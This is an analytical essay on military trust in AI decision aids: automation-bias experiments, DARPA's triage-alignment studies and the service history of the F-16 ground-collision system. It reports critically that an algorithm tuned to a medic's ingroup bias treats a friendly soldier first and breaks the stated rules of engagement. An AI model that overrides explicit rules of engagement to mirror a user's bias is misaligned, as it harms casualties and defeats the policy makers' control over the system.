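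In an Australian experiment, machine advice made no detectable difference to cadets' decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 officer cadets watch short films in 2024 and decide whether to shoot a stranger approaching friendly troops. Some films carried labels like those of image-recognition software, naming what the stranger was wearing or holding, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones significantly affected how often the cadets decided correctly. Their decisions depended on what they could see. In one set of films, they were much more likely to decide correctly when the stranger had a rifle than when he had a camera.

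With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues had also told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. A simpler reason is that the labels told the cadets little that they couldn't see on the screen. A medic looking at a casualty's leg can similarly see most of what a machine would report, but a medic reading a breathing rate from a drone 300 metres away can't check it and has little choice but to believe or discard it.

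### A little knowledge of AI

The original study included about 1,000 adults of all ages in each of nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know whether people with different backgrounds in AI rely on it differently. They scored each person on familiarity with AI, experience of using it or of programming, and answers to two quiz questions.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a modest background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They suggest that people with the least background are reluctant to rely on AI, those with a modest background trust it too much, and those with the most rely on it about as much as they should.

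The curve counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people who knew more about AI were harder to fool or that they were more stubborn. A figure in the appendix covers only changes that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these changes were corrections when background in AI was low, and nearly 70% were when it was high. So, at least among the weaker performers, people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at picking which advice to take.

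The results for the highest quiz scores rest on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 got both questions fully right. The tendency to follow the machine peaked close to the average score, so the people most inclined to follow it were ordinary members of the public. The study compared different people at one moment and did not train anyone, so it does not show whether a one-hour briefing on a triage aid would leave medics more trusting but no wiser, although a briefing could have that effect.

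Two other results bear on approval. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where one of the three features was completely hidden. That is reasonable, but it means people rely on the AI more when they are less able to check its advice. Describing the AI as well tested clearly swayed people whose general trust in AI was above the median, but had little effect on those below it. If officers respond the same way, a good test report will mostly persuade those who were already inclined to trust AI.

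### Sonar operators after a night without sleep

The best evidence from people doing their own job comes from the US Navy. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in finding threats on the seabed. The personnel searched real sonar scans to which the researchers had added target-like objects. In three of four sessions, software circled anything it classified as the main type of target, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle. The software made mistakes about as often as systems now in service, whose error rate the Navy keeps secret.

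The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours without caffeine and did the last two sessions at 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m.

| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the software (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Right cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |

The operators' stated trust fell by half a point, but they went on using the software much as before. They did not reject more cues, although the questionnaires alone would have suggested that they would. There is fairly good evidence that they rejected correct cues as often as before. The evidence on whether they accepted wrong cues more or less often is inconclusive, because the data fit a change about as well as no change.

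Smith and colleagues attribute the fall in trust mainly to fatigue. But every operator's most tired session was also the last, so three long sessions with software that kept circling rocks may have been enough to lower their trust. The study also cannot show that the software helped tired operators maintain their performance, because nobody worked without it at night. In an earlier study by the same group, operators maintained their performance just as well without help. Rested operators found 79.4% of the targets with the software and 78.7% without it, so the software they relied on gave them no measurable benefit.

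Fatigue did make the operators more confident in their false alarms. Their average confidence in these rose from 2.11 to 2.46 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct finds stayed at about 3.6. The Navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object. A similar problem could arise if a surgeon far from the front had to choose between casualties based on a tired medic's reports. The medic might make no more errors than usual but flag fewer of them as doubtful.

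### From advice to sending a vehicle

These experiments resemble a medic's use of a triage aid more closely than a commander's decision to send an uncrewed vehicle for a casualty. The medic, like the cadets, forms a view, gets a second opinion and can change course, whereas the commander has no second opinion to weigh against a first answer and can't reverse the decision once the patient is aboard. The cadets, in their early twenties, had also never had to answer for a death under their command, and misjudging a picture put no one's life at risk. That kind of responsibility could make an officer check a machine more carefully, or make it more tempting to blame the machine.

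The West Point test also left out half of automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues point out. It measured whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they failed to act because no alert came, since participants in rounds without advice had no chance to revise their answer. The sonar software missed some targets, but Smith and colleagues do not report separately how often the operators missed the same ones. Failing to act may be the more dangerous error when a machine monitors casualties. A medic with six casualties, each on a monitor, will go to the one whose alarm is sounding, and may not notice until too late that a soldier with a loose sensor is bleeding internally.

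## Experiments on delegating triage decisions to an algorithm

Every aircraft in the West Point test was either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could count the cadets' mistakes. Triage decisions are harder to score because often no answer can be proved correct. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas concert, after which more than 200 people with gunshot wounds reached a single hospital and a small team had to decide whom to treat first. Experienced surgeons could disagree about many of those decisions.

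Through its In the Moment programme, DARPA, the US defence research agency, studies whether people would delegate triage decisions to an algorithm. Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its early years, defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*). This is narrower than a general willingness to rely on a machine, because it excludes, for example, a medic who would use a triage aid only for a second opinion.

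### Why DARPA chose triage

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) defines a difficult decision as one that has no correct answer, on which trusted experts would disagree, and in which the decision-maker faces time pressure, uncertainty and conflicting values. Triage for a small unit far from help fits this definition well. Because there are no agreed answers, a medic cannot simply trust whichever algorithm is right most often. The researchers can instead study whether people trust an algorithm more when its priorities match their own.

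An experiment built on scenarios with no right answer can't show whether participants' trust is deserved. Experts disagree about whom to treat first in these scenarios, but the order would still affect which casualties survive.

DARPA divided the work among several organisations. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation. The University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on ethics, law and policy. Nearly all the results come from these teams, which DARPA pays to make triage by algorithm work.

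### From a medic's choices to an algorithm's

The researchers first look for attributes on which trusted experts differ. Hu, Ray and colleagues drew six such attributes from psychological research and interviews with triage experts in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024).

| Attribute | What a person who scores high tends to do |
|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules even when that wastes time or effort |
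| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable result to one that is better on average |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even by withholding care from those unlikely to benefit |

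The teams later worked with other attributes too, including how far a medic favours their own unit.

The researchers measure an attribute by giving people dilemmas and scoring their choices, so the scores depend on how the researchers interpret each choice. In one of Hu and colleagues' dilemmas, a medic with one inexperienced helper receives six casualties. The medic can treat three alone, who would then have a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the helper, with a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, which gives everyone a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first choice risk-averse.

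If "high" means 90%, "moderate" 50% and "low" 10%, both choices save three people on average, but the number of survivors varies less under the first (a standard deviation of about 0.7 against 1.2, if the casualties' fates are independent). The label is therefore correct for the total number of survivors. But a cautious medic might think the real risk was leaving three people to almost certain death and so choose the second option, which the scoring would record as risk-taking.

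*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) includes a dilemma in which an army medic at a remote base receives two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. The algorithm has to match a medic who scores 90 on a scale of "ingroup bias" from 0 to 100.

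The algorithm gives a language model a definition of ingroup bias and some scored examples, then has it score how strongly each option expresses that bias. The algorithm, rather than the model, then chooses whom to treat, using simple arithmetic to find the option whose score is closest to the medic's score of 90.

| | Treat the soldier | Treat the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's estimate of ingroup bias | 100 | 0 |
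| Distance from the medic's 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Researchers' own label | 100 | 10 |
| Alignment score for this choice | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The algorithm treats the soldier. Its alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the label of its choice and the medic's score, both as fractions (here, 1 − 0.10 = 0.90). For a set of many dilemmas, Adams and colleagues replace the single label with the average label of the algorithm's choices. Across their tests, algorithms set in this way had alignment scores 31% higher on average than a baseline language model that made the decision itself.

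The baseline model treated the enemy and cited the rules of engagement. The aligned algorithm chose the soldier and cited closer group affiliation, so it broke an explicit rule by matching the medic. The First Geneva Convention also allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. A medic could lawfully have treated the soldier first because the soldier's internal injuries were more urgent, but that medic would still score 100 for ingroup bias because the scoring records only the choice.

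The match is also less precise than the scores. When a dilemma has only two options, scored 0 and 100, a medic who scores 55 gets the same decision as one who scores 90. The difference between them shows only over many dilemmas with more finely graded options.

Steering the language model is probably not the hard part. Hu and colleagues described the desired attribute in the model's instructions. Without that description, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, chose the "high" option 49% of the time. With it, the model made the desired choice in 80% of cases when set to high and 76% when set to low. The researchers then ran the model five times with the desired setting and five times with the opposite one, and subtracted the second set of votes from the first. This raised the figures to 83% and 86%. Neither method had much effect on another model, Falcon. The test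 had only 62 dilemmas, but today's models are far more capable.

Soar Technology's team scores alignment differently. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) represent each person as a spread of scores instead of a single number. An average can't distinguish a medic who always makes middling choices from one who alternates between extremes. They compare the medic's spread with the algorithm's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical spreads and 1 for spreads that don't overlap. If a medic chose the soldier in nine of ten such dilemmas and the algorithm did so in five, the divergence would be about 0.15.

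Comparing spreads or averages can count a medic and an algorithm as perfectly aligned even when they disagree about every patient. For example, if the medic favours the soldier in the first dilemma and the enemy in the second, while the algorithm does the reverse, their spreads and averages are identical.

### Whom the medics trusted

For the last step, DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human, without saying which was which, and ask which one they would delegate to. Cohn and colleagues broadly followed this plan. Participants saw the choices of anonymous decision makers, rated how much they trusted each one, and said whether they would delegate similar decisions to it.

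Contrary to expectation, the first proper trial did not find that alignment on either of the two attributes it tested significantly predicted trust. "Value of life" is how much weight someone gives to saving the largest number of people, and "quality of life" is how much they favour patients who are likely to recover well. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics.

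Cohn and colleagues thought the dilemmas had been unclear and that about 12 per attribute were too few to describe a person accurately. For the full evaluation, they added estimates of how severe each casualty's injuries were, showed participants the options the decision maker had rejected, found a new way to estimate a person's spread from few answers, and cut the number of dilemmas to six. This time, alignment predicted both trust and delegation for value of life, but the results for quality of life were weak and inconsistent.

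They then developed another scoring method, which compares a person's answers with those of a larger reference group. When they applied it to the same data, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they devised it after seeing the earlier one fail for one attribute, and researchers who keep adjusting a measure will sometimes find an effect by chance. The quality-of-life result needs to be tested on new participants before anyone relies on it.

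Stronger evidence comes from CACI's evaluators. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far a patient's moral responsibility for the situation affects their priority
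- affiliation focus, or how far the medic favours their own unit
- personal safety, or how far the medic puts their own safety first in danger
- search or stay, or whether the medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating the present ones

Each participant answered dilemmas and then saw decisions by an algorithm set close to their own profile, one set far from it, and a baseline. Participants trusted an algorithm more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 when the algorithm matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Both correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

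When participants had to choose between the aligned algorithm and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which looks much more impressive than the correlation. The two findings are compatible because some people give everyone high ratings and others give everyone low ones, which weakens a correlation but makes no difference when the same person compares two algorithms. A slight preference is also enough to decide a forced choice.

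Participants had to choose between two algorithms and couldn't opt to make the decision themselves, as a medic usually could. Even someone who would never let a machine choose between two wounded friends had to pick an algorithm. The 85% therefore doesn't show that medics would delegate any of their decisions.

Cohn and colleagues hid whether the decision maker was a machine. This isolates the effect of shared priorities well, but it also leaves out a large part of trust in automation, because a medic in the field will know that a machine is deciding. The Israeli soldiers in the targeting experiments were less willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from an AI than from human officers, and medics who learned that their favourite decision maker was software might react similarly.

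The participants also made their choices on paper or on a screen, without real casualties. McVay and colleagues tested whether this matters by having people perform less scripted triage in virtual reality. They report that the attribute scores predicted behaviour there, including the order in which people treated casualties and whom they evacuated. This supports how the attributes were measured, but not the prediction that people would delegate under pressure.

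### Civilians and explanations

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues tested whether explanations have an effect beyond that of alignment. They recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, 218 through Reddit and the rest through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants decided four triage dilemmas, then saw a fictitious decision maker make either the same kind of choice as they had or the opposite one in a similar dilemma. Some participants saw an explanation, some could open one by pressing a button, and some got none.

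In all three groups, participants trusted the decision maker more when it agreed with them. The table gives the odds ratio for a higher trust rating with agreement versus disagreement, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Explanation | Effect of agreement on the odds of higher trust |
|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.87 times |
| Shown automatically | 1.97 times |
| None | 2.64 times |

The differences between the three rows could easily be due to chance. Trust was lower without an explanation, but the evidence for that was weak too (p = 0.10).

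The abstract states that explanations had the greatest effect when participants already agreed with the AI, but the coefficients, if anything, suggest the opposite. Compared with having the button, getting no explanation lowered the odds of higher trust by about 36% when the decision maker disagreed with the participant and by about 10% when it agreed. The study therefore doesn't give officials grounds to conclude that explanations are wasted on medics who disagree with a triage aid.

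The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 in the Reddit group and 0.22 in the other, so untrained civilians responded about as strongly as the military medics. This may be because people generally like decision makers who resemble them. If the effect doesn't depend on expertise, a medic's trust in a like-minded algorithm is weaker evidence that the algorithm makes good decisions.

### The second phase

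DARPA originally meant the second phase to cover triage after mass-casualty events. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the phase began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity, and aims for delegation with a human off the loop. In 2023, Turek expected the research to support both fully automated systems and ones that people could override.

Cybersecurity involves similar conflicts of values. Defenders try to keep data secret (confidentiality), unaltered (integrity) and accessible to the people who need it (availability). Disconnecting a hospital's infected network protects patients' records but leaves doctors unable to read them. If alignment also predicts delegation in cybersecurity, it is probably a fairly general feature of trust, which DARPA's *In the Moment* page describes as the programme's final goal. McVay and colleagues listed cyber defence only as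 a future direction. A positive result would also be limited evidence about casualties, because defenders can often restore a network from a backup.

The second phase also requires algorithms to match several attributes at once. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a method in which a language model scores each option on every attribute and the algorithm picks the option closest to the whole profile. The tests used chatbot answers, not casualties. Matching is difficult when attributes conflict. In an invented case, a drunk soldier from the medic's unit has crashed into a civilian, and both are badly hurt. If the medic's profile is 80 for affiliation and 70 for merit, the first score supports treating the soldier first, while the second supports starting with the civilian, who was not at fault.

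| Option | Affiliation | Merit | Total distance from profile | Distance if merit counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier | 100 | 10 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 20 + 120 = 140 |
| Treat the civilian | 10 | 90 | 70 + 20 = 90 | 70 + 40 = 110 |

The soldier is treated first if the attributes count equally, and the civilian if merit counts double. The medic's two scores don't determine which weighting is right. Kitware's algorithms now predict how relevant each attribute is to the situation, so the software makes part of the moral judgement it was supposed to copy.

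Kitware first described the programme's new target as an 85% preference for aligned algorithms over baseline ones, up from 60%. But Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That is a much stronger claim, and a policy maker who read only the later article could badly overestimate how willing medics are to delegate. McVay and colleagues' 85% matches the first description, at least for triage.

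### Whether resemblance is a good reason to trust

People may prefer a decision maker who resembles them, whether or not that decision maker saves more lives. Suppose a medic has enough blood for either one severely wounded casualty or two moderately wounded ones. The severely wounded casualty has a 30% chance of survival with blood and no chance without it. Each moderately wounded casualty has an 80% chance with blood and a 40% chance without it.

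| Who gets the blood | Severe casualty | Two moderate casualties | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The severe casualty | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| The two moderate casualties | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

A medic who always treats the worst wounded first would score low on value of life, and would probably trust an algorithm that did the same. Over 100 such situations, 50 more people would die with that algorithm than with one the medic trusted less.

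The medic might defend this choice on principle, since many people think the worst off have a special claim to help. But the medic might also be wrong about the odds. If the severe casualty had a 90% chance with blood, treating that casualty would be the better choice, saving 1.70 people on average. A medic who wrongly believed this would make the same decision as one who favoured the worst off on principle, and an algorithm built from their choices would copy the factual error as though it were a value. Showing everyone the same estimate of injury severity, as Cohn and colleagues did in their full evaluation, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

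Some of the programme's examples of cases without a right answer arguably have one. Adams and colleagues describe a bomber with massive bleeding from the abdomen and a victim with moderate bleeding from the arm. The baseline model treats the bomber, while a model set to high moral judgement treats the victim. In *ALIGN* (2025), a similarly adjusted model treats a man who tried to stop a thief first, although the thief's injuries are objectively worse. Many people would sympathise with the adjusted models' choices, but a medical authority could hardly approve them.

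The programme can reasonably reply that alignment comes on top of competence. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as AI "beyond competence", aligned to expert decision makers, and DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". On this view, the algorithm must first be medically sound, and a medic's values only decide between options that a good doctor could defend. That would rule out the choice in the bomber case. It would also require someone to check competence separately, since the delegation results measure trust rather than survival. McVay and de Visser themselves, in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* (2025), call it essential to evaluate whether aligned systems are better as well as more trusted. Kitware already generates synthetic casualties with a physiology simulator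 called Pulse, so evaluators could start by running each algorithm's choices through a simulator and counting the survivors.

Alignment can raise trust in an algorithm without necessarily making it more trustworthy. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI that really serves human goals will often have to gauge people's tendency to trust it too much, and counter that tendency if necessary. A triage algorithm that did this might sometimes have to warn a medic against trusting it too much, even when the medic agreed with it.

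Still, an algorithm's resemblance to the medic is useful when the medic hands over a decision completely. A medic with six casualties who leaves three to an algorithm can't check each choice, so it helps to know that the algorithm will do roughly what the medic would have done. The benefit comes from predictability as much as from shared values. Resemblance is less useful when the algorithm only advises, because it can't correct the medic's blind spots if it shares them.

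When medics decide whether to delegate to an algorithm, its reasons may matter as much as its choices, since an algorithm that agreed with a medic for the wrong reasons could choose differently in the next dilemma. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two. Each participant meets three AI advisers in everyday dilemmas: one matches both their decisions and their reasons, one only their decisions, and one only their reasons. Participants then say which they would consult, which they would let draft a message, and which they would let act for them. A version in which medics faced triage dilemmas would show their willingness to delegate more clearly than a forced choice between two algorithms, particularly if they could also refuse all three advisers.

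### Whose values the algorithm should have

A medic, a commander and a policy maker could each want the algorithm set differently. In the dilemma with the soldier and the enemy, the medic may want to save a friend, and the commander may want to save whichever soldiers can return to the fight soonest. The policy maker needs an algorithm that obeys the rules of engagement whoever is using it. Cohn and colleagues' first small study included the priority given to mission success as an attribute, so the method can represent a commander's concerns. But the participants in the delegation experiments were mostly medics, other medical staff or civilians, so the results don't directly show whether a commander would trust an algorithm set to a medic's values, or whether a minister would approve one.

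Approving an adjustable algorithm is harder than approving a fixed one, because the policy maker is approving every setting that someone might choose. Two soldiers with identical wounds could get different treatment because the medics on duty chose different settings. Medics' own decisions already vary in this way, but an official who approves software that allows it will have to defend the variation as policy. The obvious safeguard is to fix some attributes for everyone, for example by ruling out any preference for one's own side, and let medics adjust the rest.

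Each attribute that policy fixes leaves less room to match the algorithm to the individual medic, and that match is supposed to create the extra trust. DARPA responds that its algorithms can match groups as well as individuals. McVay and colleagues found that the difference in alignment between aligned and baseline algorithms was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores, which is some encouragement for matching groups. If medics are that similar, one setting based on a typical medic could produce much of the same trust, and a policy maker would have only one set of values to examine. An experiment could test this by letting medics choose between an algorithm set to their own profile and one set to their unit's average.

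None of this accounts for the casualty's values. McVay and colleagues list a "patient advocate" tool as a possible future use, which would bring a patient's way of life and treatment priorities into medical decisions. Soldiers could record these priorities before they deploy, and a surgeon could use them when deciding how much risk to take to save a leg. The priorities would be less useful for deciding whom to treat first, because two wounded soldiers may both have asked to be treated first.

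## What automation in service has taught commanders

The medics in DARPA's experiments had no real casualties to treat when they chose between algorithms. Four other military systems have records from service, where lives depended on how people used them: a collision-avoidance system for fighter jets, the Patriot air-defence missile, the combat system of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, and the Maven targeting software that American forces used against Iran in 2026. None of them carries or treats the wounded, so any lessons for casualty care are inferences. The fighter-jet system is the closest comparison because it is designed to save a life by taking control from the pilot.

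### A jet that pulls itself up

Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which the pilot flew an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which Lockheed Martin helped develop, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

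*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how software can stop a jet from flying into the ground. The software locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path a short distance ahead, and compares that path with the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which makes everyone aboard feel five times their normal weight. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off beforehand.

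The hardest design question was when the system should act. Older systems only warned the pilot, and a veteran writing for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, remembered their nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up. Pilots turned such systems off. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at the limit of their comfort, and rate their anxiety. The pilots accepted a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. At 500 knots, a jet covers about 390 metres in that time.

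This result ruled out relying on a warning. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, so any warning early enough to help would come at least half a second too early for pilots to tolerate. An automatic recovery does not have to wait for the pilot to react. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a warning system free of nuisance alarms, and that the designers therefore had to take the pilot out of the decision.

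The same 1.5 seconds has to allow for every error in the map, the sensors and the prediction of how the jet will respond. A more cautious trigger might have prevented a few more crashes, but only if pilots had left the system on. The developers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third. They estimated from past accidents, not from results in service, that the system would prevent up to 98% of crashes of this kind.

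The case for removing the human rests on those two seconds, but much of casualty care is slower. An evacuation vehicle choosing between two tracks could often stop and wait half a minute for its operator, provided the radio link works. An official could ask the developer of any autonomous medical system how long a person needs to respond and how long the patient has.

### Thirty years from prototype to squadron

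| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Work begins on a test F-16, using a radar altimeter to judge how close the ground is |
| 1990–92 | Engineers add a digital terrain map |
| 1996 | The Air Force's money for development runs out, and the team seeks partners abroad |
| 1997–98 | With Sweden's help, the team sets the nuisance limit and tests a version for the full range of flight |
| 2003 | The US Secretary of Defense tells the armed services to halve their accidents |
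| 2005–06 | A business case finds that fighters can meet this target only with Auto-GCAS |
| 2008–10 | The Air Force and its partners complete the research and prepare the system for production |
| 2014 | The system enters service on the F-16 |

Distrust explains only part of the delay. According to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, the early system worked, but operational aircraft could not store enough data to run it. The nuisance problem also remained unsolved until the late 1990s. Squadrons got the system sixteen years after that, and technical obstacles seem less likely to explain all of this later delay.

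ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to Auto-GCAS. Interviewees in Koltai, Ho and colleagues' *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* described a belief among some in the Air Force that crashes into the ground weed out weak pilots, so good ones would not need help. They also said that combat systems usually got money before safety systems. Advocates therefore presented Auto-GCAS as an improvement in both combat capability and safety. Who made the case also mattered to decision makers.

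The business case for Auto-GCAS changed the debate by showing that the crash rate had stayed the same despite a succession of ground-warning systems. NLR says the prospect of saving money by reducing accidents finally convinced the Pentagon. Policy makers therefore approved the system because of an accident target and a cost estimate, before ordinary squadron pilots had any experience on which to base trust. An official considering uncrewed evacuation could likewise act on good figures for rescuers' deaths without waiting for every commander to be persuaded. Commanders could still choose not to use the vehicle, as a pilot can switch off Auto-GCAS.

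The deaths that earlier adoption might have prevented drew less attention than a fatal malfunction would have. An accident board could attribute each of those deaths to the pilot.

### What pilots and engineers said

The Air Force funded a series of studies of trust in Auto-GCAS. Koltai and colleagues questioned 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) analysed the same pilots' answers in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and identified the avoidance of false alarms as the main source of trust. The pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests and its manoeuvre, which was much like the one they would have flown themselves.

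Although pilots train to be self-reliant, 64% chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale as the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with for this system, which takes the controls. At level 7, the machine acts and then informs the person. Pilots with the least exposure to the system gave the lowest answers. Of the 15 engineers Niedober and colleagues surveyed, 80% also chose level 7.

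Eleven of the pilots also marked their trust on a graph against the system's capability. Most began by trusting it less than its capability warranted and ended just below the line of perfect calibration. The engineers' marks changed in much the same way, and they said their trust followed the test data. These graphs are weaker evidence of calibration than they look, because each person estimated the system's capability as well as rating their own trust. A pilot who overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would still have marked a point on the line. The participants had also helped to develop or test Auto-GCAS, so they had reason to think well of it.

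Koltai and colleagues also studied the programme's managers but left their answers for later papers, so the evidence relevant to approval is mostly what other people said about decision makers. Pilots told the researchers that older pilots, including some now in administrative posts, might be the slowest to trust the system. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) explain in *Trusted Partners* why it matters whether such a difference comes from generation or age. A generational difference will fade as younger officers are promoted, but if people grow warier of machines as they get older, senior commanders will always be harder to persuade than the people they command.

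Some distrust of Auto-GCAS came from false rumors and confusion with another system. The researchers heard gossip that it had failed on aircraft that crashed, when none of those aircraft carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had used a different system with a similar name. Evacuation robots could easily be confused in the same way, since an army may own several models and soldiers will probably call all of them "the robot". Pilots said they were more likely to believe a fellow pilot about new technology than a manager or an engineer. If medics and commanders are similar, a medic who has loaded patients onto the vehicle may persuade them better than its manufacturer.

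Many pilots praised the system as a benefit to their colleagues without mentioning their own safety. A commander could similarly approve of triage aids for units with less experienced medics.

There were also signs of excessive trust. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto-GCAS would change how people fly, and one admitted feeling more comfortable flying lower with it. Part of the worry was about two arrowheads on the pilot's display, which move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches. They help the pilot anticipate the manoeuvre, but also show how much closer to the ground the pilot can go. Pilots who tested the system during development tended to want the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Similarly, a commander who knows that a robot can fetch the wounded might send soldiers to places that would otherwise seem too dangerous.

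### Activations and saves

Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots after Auto-GCAS entered service for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). The pilots generally received the system well, and trusted it partly because it had saved lives. They tended to attribute faults to hardware rather than to the system as a whole. The researchers were surprised when pilots reported that activations had not damaged the system's reputation.

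Most activations were probably not dramatic rescues. In a later survey of 142 operational pilots, about 12%, or roughly 17 people, had experienced an activation. That is more than the number of pilots the Air Force had counted as saved across the whole fleet by 2020. Many of the 17 must have felt the jet take over in a situation that nobody later classed as a save, and they might have called it a false alarm. Pilots did not hold such events against the system, which suggests that the work on the 1.5-second limit succeeded.

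The Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with its first save over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The best-known save came in May 2016, when a foreign trainee flying with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a tight manoeuvre. The jet was heading for the ground when the system rolled it upright and began a climb, and the pilot woke during the recovery. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reported that the Air Force then declassified the cockpit video. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* described how the trainee met the system's testers that August.

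The count of saves has risen slowly. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin gives the highest figure, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, but it is undated and may now be too low. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s carry two people.

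Claims that a system saved a life are usually hard to check, but these are fairly credible because the system triggers so late. A pilot who needs two seconds to react, and has not begun to do so 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up, would hit the ground without the system. The claims are less certain for pilots who had already started to pull up.

Saves are also rare. If 600 F-16s had carried the system from the start, ten saves by July 2020 would be about one per 350 aircraft-years of service. Few pilots will ever see a save firsthand, so they had to rely on the video and the survivor's story.

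Policy makers have continued to extend the system to more aircraft. It reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2 December 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will supply it for Israeli F-16s at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

Pilots did not trust other machines as readily. When researchers asked 166 F-16 and F-22 pilots about a proposed autonomous wingman, a robotic aircraft that would follow a human leader, the pilots worried about extra workload, reliability and the absence of a human decision maker. Some of them praised Auto-GCAS in the same interviews. A good record in evacuation may therefore, and perhaps should, add little to trust in automatic triage.

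Pilots had unusually good conditions for learning to trust Auto-GCAS. A conscious pilot feels an unwanted activation at once, can complain about it the same day, and is the person who dies if the system fails. In uncrewed evacuation, the commander who sends the vehicle does not ride on it, and the casualty who does may be unconscious. Unless somebody reports back on how each patient fared, the commander will learn only whether the vehicle arrived.

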